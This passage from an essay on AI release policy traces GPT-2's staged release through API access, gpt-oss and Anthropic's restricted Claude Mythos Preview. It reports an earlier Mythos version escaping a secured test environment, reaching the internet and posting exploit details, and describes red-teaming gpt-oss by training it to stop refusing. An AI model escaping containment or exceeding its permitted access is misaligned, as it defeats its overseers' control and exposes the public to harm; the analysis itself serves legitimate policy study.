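Propagandists and criminals used language models as the models improved, so it is hard to explain the thin record by saying that the warning was false and machine-written text was never much of a threat. DC Weekly's operators adopted GPT-3 and kept using it, and the scammers in Cambodia used language models in their daily work. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a classification based on real cases, includes clickbait articles produced in bulk and product reviews by invented people. It is easier to defend calling the warning false if it is judged only on the full GPT-2, since there is little sign that releasing that model added any harm to what the smaller versions allowed.

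OpenAI may instead have been right about the kind of harm but wrong about which model would cause it and when. If so, there should have been little abuse of GPT-2 and more as models became easier to control. OpenAI had moved towards this view by the time of the full release, when it wrote that misuse was more likely if text generators became "more reliable and coherent". Solaiman and colleagues likewise saw minimal immediate risk from people with moderate skills, because building a model into a working tool takes time. They wrote this before GPT-3 existed, so the idea was not an excuse that OpenAI invented afterwards.

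The timing roughly fits Jack Clark's view in February 2019 that the technology might become seriously dangerous in one or two years. DC Weekly switched to GPT-3 after four and a half years, though other propagandists may have started earlier without being caught. GPT-3 could also follow an instruction about tone, which GPT-2 could not do reliably.

But this explanation doesn't easily account for Weiss's result. He showed that the smallest GPT-2 was already good enough for one of the uses people feared most, yet there is little sign that anyone quickly copied him. If the model's lack of ability had been the only obstacle, campaigners should have started using it this way in 2019.

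The remaining explanation is that propagandists' main difficulty was getting people to read their text, since they could already produce it by copying articles, filling in templates or hiring writers. This predicts that better models will increase output much more than audience, and that operations will do well when they find a trusted outlet or a popular account. OpenAI's reports fit this explanation closely. According to Bot Mutiny, among the 30 influence operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

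It is unclear how much platforms did to keep fake posts from spreading, since users may simply have found the posts dull. Medicaid's website blocked Weiss's computer only after nearly 900 comments, and he easily got around the block. OpenAI's evidence is selective because it covers only the users of its services whom it caught. The higher ratings in 2026 might mean that operations have become more effective, or that OpenAI has become better at finding the effective ones.

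The evidence best supports a mixture of the last two explanations. OpenAI correctly predicted what people would use language models for, but expected it too soon, and it overestimated how much easily produced text would achieve by itself. The Iranian case suggests that the models may matter more for helping people write convincing articles than for producing text in bulk. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University and co-wrote the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Their mass-produced comments drew little attention, but the articles they had polished with ChatGPT and pitched to editors one at a time appeared in outlets with substantial audiences, one of which had nearly two million followers on Facebook.

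## How release practice changed afterwards

Before GPT-2, OpenAI and Google had put the weights of their best-known language models online. By 2023, most of the largest models ran only on their developers' own servers. GPT-2 contributed to this change, and some of its influence is well documented because several of the same people continued to work on release policy. But large models were also becoming expensive to train and profitable to sell, which gave companies a separate reason to keep the weights private.

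### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI began its work on publication norms with the March 2019 dinner that the GPT-2 decision had inspired. When Leibowicz and colleagues surveyed 20 AI researchers afterwards, one group still thought openness was best in almost all cases, another favoured a review before publication, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if researchers were going to publish less, every organisation should follow the same rules, whereas OpenAI had just set its own.

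An article in Lawfare that autumn cited this event as a sign that OpenAI was already influencing others as a "norm entrepreneur". The event is weak evidence of such influence because OpenAI co-hosted it.

The Partnership kept going for two more years. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), the two organisations held a pair of public consultations in May 2020. A year later came the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which lists GPT-2's staged release among the recent experiments in responsible publication. It makes six recommendations:

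- Researchers should report why they did the work, what harm might follow and how much computing they used.
- They should also make such harm a normal subject of conversation with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review possible harm early, while a project can still change.
- They should praise people who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should judge whether authors have thought seriously about consequences.
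- They should send risky papers to a separate panel with experts from several fields.

Some of the Partnership on AI's recommendations would have improved the argument over GPT-2. It wanted authors to focus on what their own work adds to existing capabilities, which OpenAI had not done in February 2019. It wanted figures for computing power, partly because they show who else could train a similar model, which Jeremy Howard had to guess. It also warned panels not to rely only on the risks that authors disclose, because authors would then learn to hide them.

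Staged release is a minor item in the document, one of three ways a panel might make a risky paper publishable, along with removing details and giving the code only to vetted people.

The Partnership could not enforce this advice, and most of it concerned research papers. It acknowledged that the line between publishing AI research and launching a product is often unclear. By May 2021 OpenAI had been offering its newest language model as a product for almost a year. In 2022 a group at Stanford wrote that the field lacked norms for releasing models. GPT-2 is therefore linked much more strongly to the discussion of release norms than to any rule that developers adopted.

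### GPT-3 and access without the weights

OpenAI announced its commercial service in June 2020, giving customers access to GPT-3 through an API. Customers' programs sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's continuation, but customers never received the weights.

The link to GPT-2 is explicit here. In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) answered a question about what it had previously said of GPT-2. It explained that malicious use, such as disinformation, is difficult to prevent once a model is public, and that an API let it do more. It had several means of control:

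1. It began with a private test and chose who could take part.
2. Anyone who wanted to launch an application had to pass a review, with questions about its users, its risks and how open-ended it was.
3. Safeguards such as a human check, a content filter or a limit on the length of the text could make a risky application more acceptable.
4. OpenAI said it would end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing.

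In an experiment, Max Weiss submitted 1,001 Medicaid comments written by a copy of GPT-2 whose use OpenAI could not see. If he had used OpenAI's API, his requests would have passed through the company's servers, and it could have noticed them and closed his account.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this approach and explained why it can do things that selective publication cannot. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer who shares only some of the information usually shares either too little for anyone to use the model or enough for them to use it however they like. Microsoft ran into this problem with its chatbot DialoGPT. Its researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with the published files alone, but those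 who found substitute code online could use the model without restriction.

With an API, people can use a model without having a copy of it. Shevlane argued that a developer then needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around those limits, for example by fine-tuning a copy until it no longer refuses anything. The developer can also tighten the rules later, which is impossible with weights that people have already downloaded.

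OpenAI (2024) gave a US government agency an example of the benefit of controlling access to its models. Working with Microsoft, it had found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

That is a good argument for monitoring, but it is weak evidence of how much harm OpenAI prevented, since an attacker who loses an account can switch to another model. Monitoring is also imperfect. The propaganda site DC Weekly published articles written with GPT-3 for at least two months in 2023.

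### A safety practice that also earns money

Critics noticed that the safer arrangement was also the one OpenAI could charge for. In June 2020, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* that OpenAI, which had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse, now wanted to sell the technology.

OpenAI was open about its commercial motive. It listed income first among its reasons for choosing an API, followed by GPT-3 being too large for most organisations to run, and then the risk of misuse.

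Suspicion grew in September, when Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. Other customers could still use the API, but only Microsoft would have the underlying code. *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), an MIT Technology Review article carried by ETV Bharat, reported that OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm shortly after withholding GPT-2. Many people speculated at the time that OpenAI wanted to keep the option of licensing the model.

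Oren Etzioni, who had praised the attempt at gradual release in 2019, told GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, did not blame OpenAI for becoming more commercial, which he thought it had needed to do to compete with corporate laboratories.

The speculation about GPT-2 fits the facts poorly, because OpenAI released the full model publicly in November 2019, four months after Microsoft invested in the company. The criticism of GPT-3 is stronger. Concern about misuse can explain why OpenAI kept the code from the public, but not why only Microsoft got it, when other companies could have guarded it just as well.

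Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company keeps its weights private out of concern about harm or to protect valuable technology. The Partnership on AI acknowledged the same difficulty with research papers. What a company does for people who cannot pay is better evidence of its motives. OpenAI opened a programme for academic researchers, but in 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants and was starting with a very limited number, so most of the students Anima Anandkumar had worried about in 2019 were still waiting.

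### Solaiman's scale from closed to open

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's November 2019 report, later moved to the AI company Hugging Face and continued to study release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at its first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
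| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each stage | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app for trying the model | ChatGPT |
| API | A connection for building other programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research group |

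Systems lower in the table are easier for outsiders to study, but their developers have less control over them. The second row fits awkwardly because it describes a timetable, while the others describe what people can use. Solaiman noted that GPT-2 would now count as downloadable.

Her career is stronger evidence of a link between the scale and GPT-2 than any similarity between them. According to Innovators Under 35's award profile *Irene Solaiman* (2023), OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta used her approach for ChatGPT, the new Bing and LLaMA. That description is loose for ChatGPT, since OpenAI has never published its weights.

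Staging can also fail. Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted access began.

Solaiman also found that developers had restricted language models more often since GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be fairly open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. She suggested that powerful models may need more safeguards and that many large companies had become able to build them. The timing alone does not show that GPT-2 caused the change.

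Solaiman later argued, with Bommasani and colleagues in *Beyond Release* (2025), that access to a model depends on whether people have the resources and skills to use it, as well as on what the developer makes available. Someone without the hardware to run a model can do little with its weights, while a free website can let millions of people use a fully closed model.

### A board to advise on access

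Each developer still chose its release level alone, as OpenAI had in 2019. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that this should change, because one careless company could harm everyone and developers working separately would keep repeating each other's mistakes.

One proposal was a review board for outside researchers who wanted access to a model. A developer would announce which models were available, and a researcher would submit a two- or three-page proposal covering the purpose of the work, the access it needed and the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review it, and the board would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it. General norms would emerge from many such decisions, much as judges build up law from cases.

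The board would have been more neutral than OpenAI's arrangements with its 2019 partners, but its advice would not have been binding. Other researchers would have known if a developer rejected it. Liang and colleagues also left out public access, so the board could have helped academics who wanted to study GPT-2 in February 2019 but would not have decided when OpenAI should publish the model.

They wanted to avoid both a board dominated by developers, which the public would not trust, and one that excluded developers, who might then ignore it. Leaving the final decision to the developer made it easier for companies to join, but it also meant the board could do little more than embarrass a company that refused its advice.

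More recent proposals would take the decision away from developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that staged release and structured access both leave each developer in charge of its own system. It proposes that regulators run several tiers of access, depending on whether people want a model for learning, exploration or advanced work. This would remove the commercial conflict of interest but give governments considerable power over who may use AI.

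### gpt-oss and a deliberate attempt at the worst case

After GPT-2, OpenAI released no open-weight language model until 5 August 2025, when it published two called gpt-oss. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, roughly 75 times as many as the full GPT-2. In the intervening years, OpenAI continued to publish the weights of some other kinds of model, such as its speech-recognition system Whisper.

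Competition had changed the company's position, which suggests that commercial pressure can favour openness as well as secrecy. In January 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, had reduced OpenAI's lead. Fortune (2025) reported that he admitted OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told the magazine that an open model would also let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or the API.

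OpenAI had already argued in its 2024 submission that developers should test open-weight models with the changes a malicious user could feasibly make, such as fine-tuning, because anyone with the weights can often remove the safeguards. A developer that tests only the published version may miss what the model can do after someone modifies it.

OpenAI followed this advice with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe trying to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they let it browse the web and rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

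Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a model OpenAI offered only on its own servers. In both areas, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other companies' open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance on what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

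| | GPT-2, February 2019 | gpt-oss, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main harms considered | Deceptive and abusive text, spam and phishing | Biological threats and cyberattacks |
| Purpose of fine-tuning | To show that the model could write Amazon reviews | To make the model as dangerous as possible |
| Comparison | Smaller versions, on ordinary language tests | o3 and rival open models, on tests of dangerous abilities |
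| Published threshold | None | OpenAI's "High" level |
| Decision | Withhold the full model | Publish the weights |

This is far better evidence than OpenAI offered in 2019, when critics could not tell what the company had tested or what result would have changed its mind. It still has limits. If C(m) is the model's dangerous capability after a modification m, the worst case is

max C(m)

over all the modifications an attacker could make. OpenAI's attempt shows that the maximum is at least as high as the level its researchers reached. They had more skill and computing than most attackers, so the real figure was probably not much higher that August. But the weights remain public, and someone may find a better method of fine-tuning years later.

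The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and close their accounts. The comparison with rival open models avoids this problem. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's reasoning in November 2019, because each company can point to what others have already released.

The tests also left out mass manipulation and disinformation, the danger that had worried OpenAI most in 2019. In its 2024 submission, the company still counted personalised persuasion among the high-risk areas it tested. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), by April 2025 it no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI could therefore publish gpt-oss, a far more capable model than GPT-2, without the kind of study that Cornell had done on GPT-2.

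### How people involved judge the decision now

Jack Clark, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, is the most self-critical. Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that every misuse listed in the February 2019 post had since happened, but mostly with much better models, much later and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use so far had been filling the web with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

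He attributed part of the mistake to how OpenAI's staff had imagined misuse. They had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but few groups had OpenAI's skills. Misuse spread when companies built websites that anyone could use. He also thought OpenAI should have done more experiments. For example, it had warned about impersonation without testing it. The later study of news articles, by contrast, gave people something factual to discuss.

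Clark suspected that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it outright, because some of them wanted to prove the company wrong. That fits the motives some of them gave, though access to the model would not have been reduced, since OpenAI would have released it itself.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted two views of progress. In the first, artificial general intelligence will arrive in a sudden jump, and a developer can only practise for it. OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to this view. In the second, progress is continuous, and the best way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it. OpenAI now favours this approach, called "iterative deployment".

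Miles Brundage denied that the first view played any part in the GPT-2 decision. In posts quoted by Nolan, he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each step.

They disagree about both the history and the lesson, and Brundage has the better case on the history. OpenAI had given almost the same account in its 2024 submission, saying that it experimented with a staged release, saw no significant misuse and became confident enough to publish the full model. Clark's essay is also evidence against the idea that staff expected a sudden jump. He recalled that the four GPT-2 models' scores had risen with size and that his colleagues could already imagine the larger successors. But Brundage's description fits the period after May 2019 better than it fits February, when OpenAI had announced no further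 steps.

The lesson matters more for future releases. Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before slowing down. A simple comparison of costs shows what is wrong with such a rule. Suppose that p is the probability that waiting will prevent a serious harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if

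p × H > C

When H is very large, this can be true even if p is small. Someone who demands overwhelming evidence will act only when p is close to one, however bad the harm would be.

OpenAI did not state such a rule. In the same document, it said that the best time to reduce a risk is before it fully materialises, and that it might limit some future systems to trusted users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos in 2026. But Brundage was objecting to how the GPT-2 example makes caution look like a product of an outdated theory.

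Other critics questioned iterative deployment itself. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that the approach works best when a company releases small changes often, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from the old ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that if AI improves exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm will always respond too late.

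Clark's essay suggests that a developer's own estimates of p and H may be poor, because OpenAI's staff understood GPT-2 as well as anyone and still misjudged when people would misuse such models and how much it would matter. By 2024 this mistake had made Clark wary of using imagined risks to justify strict laws, such as requiring a licence to develop AI, because governments seldom give up powers once they have them. He remained confident in the February 2019 post's proposal that governments should systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

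## Whether the warning made later warnings less credible

Critics have compared AI companies to the boy who cried wolf. They argue that if GPT-2 was a false alarm, people will be slower to believe the next company that calls a model dangerous, even if that company is right.

A good test came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at breaking into software. Many people immediately thought of GPT-2. Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had helped write OpenAI's 2019 post.

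### "Scare, hype, release"

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that from GPT-2 to Mythos the same people have repeatedly frightened the public, enjoyed the press coverage and then released the model anyway. He called this routine "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the Mythos warning.

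In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport treated such episodes as a reason to discount almost entirely what AI companies say about their own models. He quoted the commentator Mo Bitar, who compared Anthropic's launches to Apple's yearly iPhone launches, with "existential dread" as the product. Davi Ottenheimer titled a post on his security blog, flyingpenguin, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, after the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

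The fable of the boy who cried wolf fits GPT-2 imperfectly, because the boy knew there was no wolf, whereas OpenAI had admitted it was unsure. But trust depends on what people remember, and many remember the headlines, so a company can hedge its warning carefully and still get a reputation for false alarms. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* opens with the claim that OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase that came from the press. Marcus attributes the same words to Anthropic, which did not use them in its April announcement either.

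### What Anthropic disclosed

Mythos is a general-purpose language model, but the April warning was only about its ability to find flaws in software and build working attacks that use them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model could do this better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

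Anthropic described three cases in which the software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The second was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. In the third, Mythos combined several flaws in Linux to turn ordinary user access into complete control of the machine.

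Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained the method the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Many copies then worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

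They also compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. One test used flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had since repaired. Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos built 181 working exploits. In another test, Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos took full control of ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6 took full control of none. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but an attacker can run the test as often as the budget allows and may need only one success.

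Anthropic employees with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a finished one the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists this ability to build complete attacks as one of the main reasons for the restricted launch.

Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities and behaviour. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was its first for a model it was not selling. The Decoder highlighted an incident in which an earlier version of Mythos escaped from a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its exploit on public websites. This is awkward for a company to admit, but it also makes the product sound powerful.

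Eleven outside organisations joined the launch as partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a similar model, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

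### What Anthropic held back

Besides the model, Anthropic withheld the details of almost every flaw it had found. Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the flaws had not yet been repaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic could notify the maintainers and wait for repairs, so the term "responsible disclosure" fitted.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this secrecy made some of their claims difficult to verify. They partly made up for it by publishing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can feasibly construct a different document that produces the same code. Anthropic promised to publish each underlying document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. A reader can then compute the document's hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that Anthropic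 already had the document in April.

Publishing a hash of a document that describes a flaw prevents a company from inventing its evidence afterwards, but until the document is released, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious. OpenAI could have done something similar in February 2019, for example with the results of any private misuse tests.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of the same class at scale, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards on a less risky Opus model first. Requiring such safeguards was a clearer condition for release than OpenAI gave for GPT-2, but Anthropic did not say how well they had to work.

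### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently and described the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

The institute had also built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. If that reflects its real success rate, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

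1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the simulation was easier than a real attack because no defenders tried to stop the model and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment.

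Newport had read some early independent tests as a sign that Mythos was little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. One of the institute's results partly supports him: Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, a much smaller gap than 181 exploits against two. But Mythos sometimes completed all 32 steps, which matters because an attacker who fails at the last step gains nothing.

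Other people in security had noticed a change before the announcement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer quoted by The Decoder, said that the AI-written bug reports his team received had been obviously poor until about a month earlier, when "the world switched". He was talking about AI tools in general, so his remark supports Anthropic's claim about the trend but also suggests that some of the danger would have existed without Mythos.

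In flyingpenguin's *The National Academies Launders Mythos*, Ottenheimer wrote that the security company AISLE had detected flaws that Mythos had found using all eight open-weight models it tried, one of which cost only $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). If attackers can already find the same flaws with models anyone can download, withholding Mythos protects people less than Anthropic implied. However, recognising a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack, and Anthropic's strongest figures are about the attacks.

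### How many of the thousands were real?

The figure of "thousands" of flaws drew the most criticism. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that it depended on only 198 manual reviews, and that many of the flaws were in older software or were impossible to exploit. Ottenheimer complained that the system card gave no count of the flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate (how often the model reports a flaw that is not there).

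Anthropic had reported the 198 reviews in its technical post. Security contractors agreed exactly with Claude's rating of a flaw's severity in 89% of them, and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the reviewers first, so the results may not hold for the rest. This is a bigger problem than the number of reviews, since a random sample of 198 would have a margin of error of only about four points. Agreement about severity also doesn't measure what share of the reports turned out to be wrong.

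The company published a fuller count later. Ottenheimer set out the figures from its update:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by a person or security firm | 1,752 |
| Real, at 90.6% of those checked | about 1,590 |

Even if every unchecked finding were false, Mythos would have found roughly 1,590 real flaws, which is still a lot but fewer than the "thousands" of serious ones in the announcement. If the 90.6% rate held for all 6,202 findings, the number would be about 5,600. Choosing between these figures requires knowing how Anthropic picked the findings to check.

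The share of reported flaws that are real also varies between programs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received Mythos's results for curl's code. The results listed five flaws. Only one was real, and its severity was low. A maintainer would have to check about 1.1 reports to find one real flaw at Anthropic's rate, and five at Stenberg's.

False positives waste a defender's time, but they matter less to an attacker, who can run an exploit to see whether it works. The criticism therefore weakens Anthropic's claim about how many flaws Mythos found more than its claim that the model was dangerous. The 181 Firefox exploits were working programs, so they were not false positives.

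### Two months or four?

Marcus wrote his essay in June 2026, when Anthropic made a Mythos model generally available. He pointed out that the world had not ended, and that a model that had been too dangerous in April was suddenly safe enough to sell once the company had "tacked some guardrails on".

In October, Amodei defended Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos-class models in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the company first had the models in February and released them in June, after strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months over competitors as a result.

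Marcus's account makes the delay two months and Amodei's makes it four. Both have the dates right. Marcus counts from the announcement on 7 April, and Amodei from the time Anthropic had the models. The first method misses any time the company spent holding the model back in silence. The second counts ordinary testing as caution, since no developer sells a model on the day it finishes training. The delay due to the warning is

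date of general release − date the company would otherwise have released the model

Anthropic has not published the date it would otherwise have launched the model. The delay was two months if it would have launched in April, and three if it could have launched in March. GPT-2's nine months are counted from its announcement, so two months is the fairer comparison.

The June release is consistent with the April announcement, in which Anthropic said it wanted to release such models once it had safeguards. Anthropic also kept some abilities restricted. Since October, security professionals who want versions that block fewer requests have had to apply through a programme with three levels of access. Because the model runs on Anthropic's servers, the company can still tighten the rules.

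Whether the safeguards justified the release depends on how hard they are to defeat. Based on tests by its own staff and by outsiders, Anthropic concluded in the system card for its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Marcus offers no evidence that the safeguards failed. His stronger point is that the company that profits from the attention also decides when the danger has passed.

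Amodei responded to that too, listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, including the delay to Mythos, strict biological safeguards and a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. Such decisions are better evidence of sincerity than statements, because a company that did not believe its own warning would be less willing to lose money over it. But the net cost of delaying Mythos is unclear, because Anthropic lost sales but gained enormous publicity, and its partners were due to pay for the model once their free credits ran out.

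The delay probably gave defenders an advantage. Anthropic reported in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. That was six months after the announcement, about as long as it took two students to publish a copy of GPT-2. Few people could do much with that time in 2019, but in 2026 software companies could use it to repair known flaws. At first, though, Anthropic's reviewers and the maintainers could handle only a small share of them.

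### GPT-2 and Mythos side by side

The two episodes look alike mainly because both companies withheld a model and made headlines. They differ in the evidence outsiders had at the time. OpenAI's case for withholding GPT-2 also changed considerably between the first announcement and the full release.

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-2, November 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | False news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | The same, plus extremist propaganda | Attacks on the software behind banks, hospitals, power grids and other services |
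| Likely abuser | Mostly unspecified | Three tiers, from curious amateurs to governments | Criminals and hostile states, with help for people who lack security training |
| Measured gain over existing tools | None for any harmful task | 0.19 points in credibility over the next smaller GPT-2 | 181 Firefox exploits, against 2 for Opus 4.6 |
| Outside check | Journalists tried it, and a few outsiders read drafts of the post | Studies by partners under contract to OpenAI | Tests by the AI Security Institute, and repairs by software maintainers |
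| Conditions for release | None, only a promise to discuss the strategy again | No strong evidence of misuse, without a threshold | Safeguards tried first on a less risky model, without a threshold |
| What was left out, and why | Larger models, training code and data, for fear of misuse | How many forums OpenAI searched, without a stated reason | Details of over 99% of the flaws, until maintainers repair them |

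The Mythos column is the strongest in nearly every row, but Anthropic measured the model's gain mainly against its own earlier model, as OpenAI had compared the full GPT-2 with a smaller one. Both comparisons are weak because an attacker would have compared the new model with everything on the market. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws.

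None of the columns contains a threshold, though the idea was familiar by the time Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI had used one for gpt-oss in 2025.

### What a bare warning is worth

Willison had the fable of the boy who cried wolf in mind when he wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he still expected that Anthropic's caution was justified this time. Probability theory explains why a suspicious reader can reasonably believe such a warning.

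Suppose that a reader thinks there is a probability p that a new model is seriously dangerous. Let d be the chance of seeing a given piece of evidence if the danger is real, and f the chance of seeing it if it is not. After seeing the evidence, the reader should believe in the danger with probability

p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

The result depends heavily on f. A company will usually issue a warning if its model is dangerous, but it may also issue one because it is mistaken, overcautious or eager for publicity. The following numbers are invented, and the reader starts at 10% in every row:

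| What the reader learns | Chance if danger is real (d) | Chance if it is not (f) | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company issues a warning without evidence | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| The same warning, from a company known for false alarms | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| Outsiders confirm alarming test results | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| The company reports such results, and nobody can check them | 80% | 30% | 23% |

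An unexplained warning from a company with no history of false alarms raises the reader's belief in the danger from 10% to only 17%. If the company has a bad reputation, belief rises only to 11%. The loss is small because an unexplained warning has little effect even when the company has a clean record. Evidence that outsiders have confirmed raises belief to 64%, whatever the reader thinks of the company.

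A bad reputation does more damage in the last row, where only the company can see the evidence. The reader has to allow for the chance that the company exaggerated or selected favorable results, and belief falls from 64% to 23%. A developer with a history of false alarms therefore has the most to gain from letting outsiders test its model.

In February 2019, OpenAI offered something between a warning with no evidence and one backed by results that outsiders hadn't checked. Anthropic's April 2026 publications included many of the company's own results and some that outsiders could confirm. A reader who initially gave each warning a 10% chance of being true should have raised that estimate much more in 2026 than in 2019, even if the GPT-2 episode had made that reader more suspicious.

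### Has anyone measured the loss of trust?

The cried-wolf argument is a factual claim that people believed later warnings less because of GPT-2. Marcus and Newport assert that warnings lost credibility, but neither measures whether they did. Their essays show that GPT-2 and similar episodes have given sceptics a ready argument, but not that the public or governments became less willing to listen.

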